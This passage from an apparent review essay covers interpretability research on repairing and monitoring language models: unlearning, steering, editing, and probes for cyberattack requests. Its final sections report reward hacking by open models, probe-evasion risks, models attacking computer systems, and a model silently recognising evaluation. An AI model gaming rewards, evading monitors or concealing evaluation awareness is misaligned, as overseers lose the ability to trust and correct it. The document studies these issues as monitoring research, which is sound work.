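Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They trained models to store personal details of invented people in chosen weights, then used AUROC to measure whether unlearning methods changed those weights. AUROC here is roughly the chance that a chosen weight changed more than one outside the chosen set, and guessing gives 0.5. The strongest existing method stopped the smaller model from giving out email addresses, but its AUROC was only 0.515, so it had barely targeted the chosen weights.

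A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915 and removed the addresses about as well. The researchers also attacked the models by training them on other people's details and then asking about the deleted ones up to 200 times. Models using this method leaked the fewest addresses, but the strongest existing method protected phone and driving licence numbers equally well.

The studies agree that researchers can change what a model outputs without changing the weights that store the information, but they differ on whether knowing which weights those are helps. Lee and colleagues ran the same method at the right and wrong locations, which is the cleaner test. Boglioni and colleagues compared their location-informed method with three different methods, so part of its advantage may come from the method rather than the location. But they also tested whether the deleted information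 could be recovered, which Lee and colleagues' scores do not measure. Knowing the location may matter little for changing an answer but more for making the change last.

### Four methods on medical cases

Correcting a model's mistakes is a different problem from making it forget. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 to be harmless. A physician had written half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

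Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it gave a random hazard a higher score than a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues then tried to turn this information into better answers with four methods:

- **Concept steering.** The second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can set by hand. The researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
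- **Feature steering.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14 and fixed 20 hazard-related features at their average level in the cases Qwen had got right.
- **Activation patching.** They took the average hidden state for detected hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added the resulting vector at layer 22.
- **Truthfulness steering.** They added a vector calculated in much the same way at layer 23.

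The last two are nearly the same method under different names, since what the paper calls activation patching is a form of steering.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
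| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The concept results cover only the physician-written cases. The effects look like general disturbance, because setting hazard concepts to zero should make a model less alert to hazards, and random concepts worked about as well. The strongest vector at layer 23 gave the best result, correcting 24% of the missed hazards but losing 6% of the correct detections. Basu and colleagues conclude that steering a model's hidden states while it runs may have fundamental limits.

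The study is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It describes a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its behavior, calculated by subtracting the model's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These metrics measure different things, since AUROC depends on how the probe ranks hazards against harmless cases, while the detection rate ignores harmless cases. On accuracy over all 400 cases, the probe scores 96% and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points.

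Even the 96% may overstate how much hazard information Qwen represents. The physician-written half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. Labelling every physician-written case a hazard and every other case harmless would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than Qwen is. The probe may have picked up the difference in writing style, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer tested. Testing the probe on the physician-written cases alone would help settle this.

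The program that scored the replies also failed to recognize many good answers, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 0.451 to 0.729, which suggests that Qwen had caught about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering results, because the same program scored the replies with and without steering. But they built their steering vectors by comparing detected hazards with missed ones. If many of the missed cases differed only in phrasing, the vectors may partly encode phrasing, and a reply that only switched to "call your doctor" would count as a correction.

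The sparse autoencoder had little chance of working because it learned 16,384 features from 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. Fixing the features changed no detections in any condition, including the random control. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but an error in the setup could produce the same result, and they had no positive control to rule that out.

The researchers didn't test a random vector at the most successful setting because they reached their computing limit. At half that strength, the steering vector corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while a random vector lost 6 more than it corrected, so the steering vector probably does have a specific effect. It's harder to tell whether it improves triage, because the researchers built it from the same 144 hazards they tested it on and don't report how often it caused false alarms in harmless cases.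 False alarms matter here because a vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would correct every missed hazard.

The study shows that adding one averaged vector at one layer left most of the errors in place. Ding and Zhang found something similar with questions about cause and effect, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for actions. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the model's whole state over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases. A site may therefore contain information that can be used for steering even when adding a single direction there doesn't change the output.

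### Removing an error that the probe detected

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a probe to decide when to intervene. They gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes detected the wrong value with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. The same probes could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

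When the probe detected an error, Goel and colleagues told the model to check its work, had it redo the previous step, or sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one whose hidden state looked least like an error. Redoing the previous step removed the wrong value and cut the share of problems the probe flagged from between 96% and 100% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. The researchers take this as evidence that what the probe detects is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

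A simpler reason not to expect a large gain is that the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps contained no errors. Inserting errors lowered this by just 4 to 8 percentage points, so most of the failures would have happened anyway, and undoing the inserted error alone could not fix them. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step fixed 21 answers and spoiled 16, a net gain of 5 answers, or about 8 percentage points. That is roughly as much as this kind of remedy could be expected to achieve.

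The results also depended on the type of error.

| Inserted error | Problems | Redo the previous step: fixed / spoiled | Choose among samples: fixed / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Percentage of the wrong amount | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

Telling this model to check its work changed nothing. Goel and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the type of error, but they cannot yet identify the type automatically. With 9 to 16 problems of each type, most of these differences could also be due to chance. The clearest is the advantage of redoing the step after a unit error.

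### Repairs that did follow from a located mechanism

A more successful repair started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice. Earlier work on function vectors had copied the outputs of attention heads from one prompt to another. This experiment adapted that method by copying outputs from the original model to the badly trained one while both processed the same prompt. A search through 1,008 attention heads and MLP slices selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. Another language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which method had produced them.

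| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Badly trained model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads nearly restored the original model's behaviour and left accuracy on unrelated science questions at 100%. The same approach worked less completely on a Llama model, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. Copying the heads is still a diagnostic intervention, because the original model must run alongside the repaired one.

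The choice of heads evidently mattered, since copying them moved the model 8.0 logits towards safe answers on multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.5 for 17 parts chosen at random. However, the random parts had not gone through the same search, and the judge did not evaluate written answers produced with them. The repair succeeded by changing only attention heads, even though the bad training had changed only MLP weights, as Hase and colleagues would have predicted.

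Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that understanding a mechanism can help. They distinguished two stages in how a model recalls a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. MLPs in some layers first look up the sport and add it to the hidden state at the athlete's name, and later components carry it to the output. To find the lookup layers for the sports facts, they trained a probe at each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to replace the facts.

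In three models, these edits were harder to undo than fine-tuning the whole model or editing the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing. The old answers were less likely to come back when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the old facts. The edits also did less damage to other abilities. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues think this is because causal tracing favours the components that carry a fact to the output. Changing those can leave the fact in the hidden state, where asking a different question may still retrieve it. Their result fits the finding by Boglioni and colleagues that targeting the right weights can make a change last longer.

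Training only the weights linked to an error can also limit side effects. *RESCUE* (2026) located five circuits behind recurring errors in maths problems and trained only the weights in one circuit at a time. Accuracy on the public GSM8K problems stayed at or above its original 80% in every case and reached 86% in one, while the average score on eight other benchmarks changed by less than a point. The same training on an equally large random set of weights would show how much of this depends on finding the right circuit.

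Other targeted repairs recover much less. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied models that change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. It predicted that failures confined to a few layers would be easier to repair than failures spread through the model. Steering recovered only 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, where they were localised, and 7.2% and 5.2% in two models where they were not. This matches the prediction, but with so few models the ordering could easily have another cause.

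A diagnosis can be useful without involving a model's internals. *LegendBench* (2026), which tests how well models read chart legends, identified the skills Qwen3-8B was worst at and fine-tuned the model on examples of them. This improved accuracy more than the same amount of training on randomly chosen examples.

### Reasoning back from a repair to its cause

A successful repair does not always confirm the diagnosis behind it, though people often assume it does. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where this inference looked very strong but was wrong. Earlier work had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes on them best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads did clearly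 better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they trained a small change, restricted to those heads, that made truthful answers more likely than false ones. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training all the heads, and it often worked equally well at the random heads. The chosen heads' original advantage had come from the steering method, which relied on the same activation statistics as the probes and so worked poorly wherever the probes did. A fair random control therefore needs an edit tuned as carefully as the one being tested.

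Restricting the edit to a single head did not solve the problem. Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of the edits worked as well as training the whole model. None of those 5 heads had a high probe score.

These numbers make it possible to estimate how much a successful repair should change a researcher's mind. By Bayes' rule:

odds after success = odds before × P(success at the right site) / P(success at a wrong site)

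In this experiment, about 5 in 24 random heads worked, or 21%. Even if the right head always worked, a success would multiply the odds that the tested head is the right one by at most 1/0.21, or 4.8. For a head picked at random from the 1,024, the odds would rise from 1:1,023 to about 1:213. If nearly every site works, as with the sets of 16 heads, a success barely changes the odds.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports a repair with the same ambiguity. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly called 9.11 larger than 9.8 in chat format but not in a simpler format. Intervening on any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 corrected the error every time, and seven were never enough. Because 12,870 different sets of eight are possible, the repair supports a claim about the even-numbered heads in that layer as a group but gives no reason to single out any particular set.

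A successful repair shows that the change is enough to produce the right answer on the questions tested. If the repair alters only one site and doesn't itself supply the answer, it also shows that the rest of the model can use the altered state. It doesn't show that the original fault was at that site, that no other site would work, or that the model normally produces right answers in this way.

A failed repair is hard to interpret. When *Fragile Reasoning* applied ROME to a Qwen model, most of the edited outputs were malformed and slightly more answers were wrong than before. The fault may have been spread too widely for a local edit, as the paper concludes, or ROME may have been the wrong tool, since it was designed to replace facts.

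A diagnosis is better supported when it correctly predicts something that we would not expect from a lucky repair. Hase and colleagues list three questions that a single successful edit does not answer: whether edits work better where the evidence for the site is stronger, whether the site is necessary, and whether it is the best one available. The diagnosis might also predict which of the model's wrong answers the repair will correct. *EvalRx* (2026), a system that diagnoses and repairs AI models, separates claims that a repair worked from claims about why it worked. It attributes the improvement to the diagnosed mechanism in two of its three case studies, and reports the third as an improvement whose cause is unresolved.

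If retraining layer 10 of the weekday model worked as well as retraining layer 30, the researchers could use either repair, but neither would be evidence that layer 30 was at fault.

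## Judging whether a fix is fit for use

Developers can release a repaired weekday model without knowing which layer caused the error, but they need to know whether the improvement will persist when people use it. A change that works in a diagnostic experiment can fail in several ways after release, and each needs its own test.

| Test | Failure it catches | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| No answer labels at run time | Someone must know the answer before the fix can produce it | Back-patching, where Biran and colleagues found the right layers by checking the output |
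| Free writing over the full vocabulary | The right answer wins only because the test excludes its competitors | Garcia's retrained digit rows: 60.7% among nine digits, 0% in free writing |
| New wordings, formats and lengths | The fix suits only the prompts it was built on | Rows trained on Garcia's synthetic prompts, which cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6% |
| Questions the model already got right, and unrelated tasks | The fix breaks more than it mends | Hu's answer selector, which corrected 5 answers and spoiled 15 |
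| Comparison with a good prompt and ordinary fine-tuning | A simpler remedy works as well | Asking three models to enumerate a list before counting it, which brought them to at least 97% |
| Cost and delay | The fix is too slow or expensive to run | Copying 17 attention heads from a healthy model, which must run beside the faulty one |
| Several random seeds | One training run was lucky | Garcia's LoRA change on mixed tasks: 71.5% to 89.0% over five runs |

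What counts as ordinary use depends on the product. Choosing among seven weekdays is ordinary use in a calendar app where the model only has to pick one of seven buttons. It is not ordinary use in a chatbot, so tests for a chatbot should include questions whose answers the fix should not change, such as which day is named after Thor.

The comparison with prompting is fair only if researchers put as much effort into the prompt as into the fix, and it should include the compute needed to run each one. Telling the weekday model to count off the weeks might add 50 tokens to every reply. A LoRA correction takes more compute up front, for training, but it can run with no added delay because developers can add it to the original weight matrix before release.

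### When side effects outweigh the gain

Suppose a change mends a share m of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. If the model was wrong on a share e of the questions, then:

change in accuracy = m × e − b × (1 − e)

A fix that corrects a fraction m of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones raises accuracy only if the initial error rate e is greater than b / (m + b). In the clinical triage study, the most effective steering vector corrected 24% of the missed hazards and broke 6% of the correct detections, so the break-even error rate is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. If fewer than 20% of the answers were wrong to begin with, the vector would break more answers than it corrected.

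| Wrong before, per 100 questions | Mended | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 13.2 | 2.7 | +10.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.7 | −4.5 |

The model in that study missed 55% of the hazards, which is well above the break-even point for those cases. In a model that missed only 10%, the same vector would break more answers than it corrected, assuming it did each at the same rate as in the study.

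The break-even point is also uncertain. The 6% comes from 4 broken answers out of 65, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Even if the 24% were exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from 9% to 38%. Researchers often test a fix mainly on questions the model gets wrong, but they need just as many that the model already answers correctly.

The calculation also treats every answer as equally important. If breaking a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the break-even point rises to 0.18 / 0.42, or 43%.

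Applying the fix only where an error is likely can greatly lower the break-even point. Suppose a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the developers steer only the flagged answers. If these respond to steering as the others do, the fix corrects 19.2% of the errors and breaks 0.6% of the correct answers, so the break-even point is 3%.

A fix can damage each unrelated task only slightly and still lower overall accuracy. If one request in 100 is about weekdays, raising accuracy on those by 25 points adds 0.25 points overall. Losing half a point on the other 99 subtracts 0.495 points. A half-point drop could easily go undetected on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

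### A standard for the whole field

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work in general by what people can do with it. They call a study actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a goal outside interpretability. They rate studies on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action is useful.

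For the weekday model, "the fault seems to be in the late layers" would rate low on both concreteness and validation. "Retrain the MLP in layer 30 on these 5,000 examples" is concrete but has no validation until someone does it and measures the effects.

A high rating on both dimensions doesn't mean that the explanation behind the action is correct. Orgad and colleagues rate ROME, the fact-editing method, high on both. ROME's developers used tracing to choose which layer to edit, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where ROME's edits succeed. Orgad and colleagues treat an explanation's faithfulness to the model as a separate criterion, which researchers should test by intervening on the model.

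Their checklist has six steps. Researchers should:

1. define the problem they eventually want to solve;
2. identify who would act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or regulators;
3. propose concrete actions;
4. carry out those actions themselves where possible and measure the effects;
5. use large models and realistic data;
6. judge success by practical criteria.

The practical criteria are beating standard baselines, working across settings and seeds, leaving other abilities intact and giving explanations that the intended audience can use. The paper that lists them also criticizes researchers for too often comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which it calls "grading on a curve". These criteria cover most of the tests for a deployable fix, but they omit running costs and whether the fix needs answer labels at run time.

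The main objection comes from defenders of exploratory research. David Bau argued in 2025 that curiosity should guide interpretability because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree. They cite an early study that described MLPs as a kind of memory. It recommended no particular action but helped inspire later work on editing models. They want the field to keep track of practical value without requiring it from every study. They therefore concede most of Bau's point, and they leave it unclear how a reviewer should treat an excellent study with no application.

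They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model works. Wang and Veitch's successful edits to random attention heads showed that this evidence can be weak.

Some large research teams have moved in the direction Orgad and colleagues recommend. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted its focus from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

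### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. Each method had to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. The researchers used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Another language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

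overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero. The researchers chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

Prompting gave the best results, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. ReFT-r1, a new method, was the only one working on hidden states that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

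Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underestimated sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, rather than having a language model guess what each feature represents, as researchers usually do. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each set of posts and chose a steering strength for each feature separately, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. Steering the 9-billion-parameter model this way scored nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting.

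The improvement is useful to someone who wants one of the concepts that matched well, but less useful to someone whose concept has no matching feature. The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because the LoRA score appears to come from the original benchmark, which used different concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline because these models were trained to follow instructions. That helps explain why prompting wins, but a developer would still choose the method that works best. A stronger argument for steering is that prompting has weaknesses this benchmark does not measure. For example, Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can get around prompts. The ranking also may not carry over to repairs, because adding a topic to a reply is a different task from correcting a wrong answer.

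The second part of the benchmark tested how well methods could detect whether a text contained a concept. Methods that read hidden states did best, including the simple difference between averages. A vector that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at steering towards it.

### Probes that watch for cyberattacks

A developer can use that strength by deploying a probe as a monitor, which reads hidden states and raises an alarm without changing what the model computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's request.

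Having a second language model check every request can double the running cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe instead uses hidden states that already exist, and the best ones here cost over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier. Attackers' requests are difficult to detect because they look much like those of security staff and ordinary programmers.

The standard probe designs, trained mainly on short prompts, failed on long ones. The simplest design, which averages the scores it gives each token, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

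Suppose, for example, that the probe gives harmful tokens a score of 5 and harmless ones −1. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 1,000 tokens, its average score is −0.993, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest token score instead would catch the attack but cause false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would contain at least one high-scoring token. When the researchers trained a probe to average scores and then had it use the highest ones, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

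Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes:

- **Attention probe.** This existing design learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. On long prompts, the harmful part still gets diluted.
- **MultiMax probe.** Several scoring units each pick their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up those scores.
- **Rolling-window probe.** This takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single stray token has less influence.
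- **AlphaEvolve probe.** AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, tried about 2,500 designs. The two that the researchers kept both resembled MultiMax.

The table gives error rates on new data. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories to disguise them.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, disguised |
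|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

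Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The new designs did nearly as well without long training prompts. No classifier was best at everything. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, while Flash missed 14%.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If 100 of every million short requests were attacks, the rolling-window probe would catch about 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a single weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighted error was 2.0% for Flash, 2.6% for the rolling-window probe and 6.2% for the averaging probe.

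They then paired a probe with a prompted language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When it passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. Pairing the two could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

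The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. Choosing the best seed lowered a typical design's weighted error by only 0.3 points, whereas the best design beat the averaging probe by 3.9 points. Reporting the best of 100 runs would be misleading as a measure of how well a method usually works. For a product, choosing the best run is reasonable because the developers will deploy only that version, but they must measure its performance on data they did not use to choose it.

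Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only monitors that read users' requests, not the model's replies.

### When a monitor needs causal evidence

Google could deploy these probes without showing that Gemini uses the information they detect. An alarm triggers a response outside the model, such as blocking the request, so the probe only has to predict well on the requests it will receive. If the probe itself computes that a request is harmful, that would undermine a claim about what Gemini represents, but the alarm would work just as well. Several of the Gemini probes therefore include small MLPs, which let them extract more from the model's activations. It is still important to control for memorisation and overlap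 between training and test data, since both make a probe look more accurate than it will be in use.

Causal evidence is more useful when the model may change in response to the monitor. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks, counting cases such as reasoning about hidden tests or copying a memorised solution. The probes caught some cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

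The researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by comparing average hidden states on simple, artificial code examples. To check that it was more than a chance correlation, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure and not just a quirk of the code examples, but it doesn't show that a model relies on it when cheating.

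That hardly matters for raising alarms, but Goodfire also hopes to keep models from learning to cheat. If developers penalised a model in training whenever the probe raised an alarm, the model might learn to change what the probe measures and go on cheating. This would be easier if the direction played no part in the cheating. It would be somewhat reassuring if removing the direction made the model cheat less and a matched control did not, but the model could still learn another way to cheat.

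Causal evidence would also help developers steer the model away from the behaviour or explain to the public why it occurred. It might help them predict whether an alarm will keep working on new kinds of input, although testing the alarm on such inputs is more direct.

### Translating hidden states into text

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar turn towards monitoring at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now focuses more on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to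 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Another reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate hidden states into text. They start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to rebuild the state from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that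 the model sometimes recognised, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples, and it can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.
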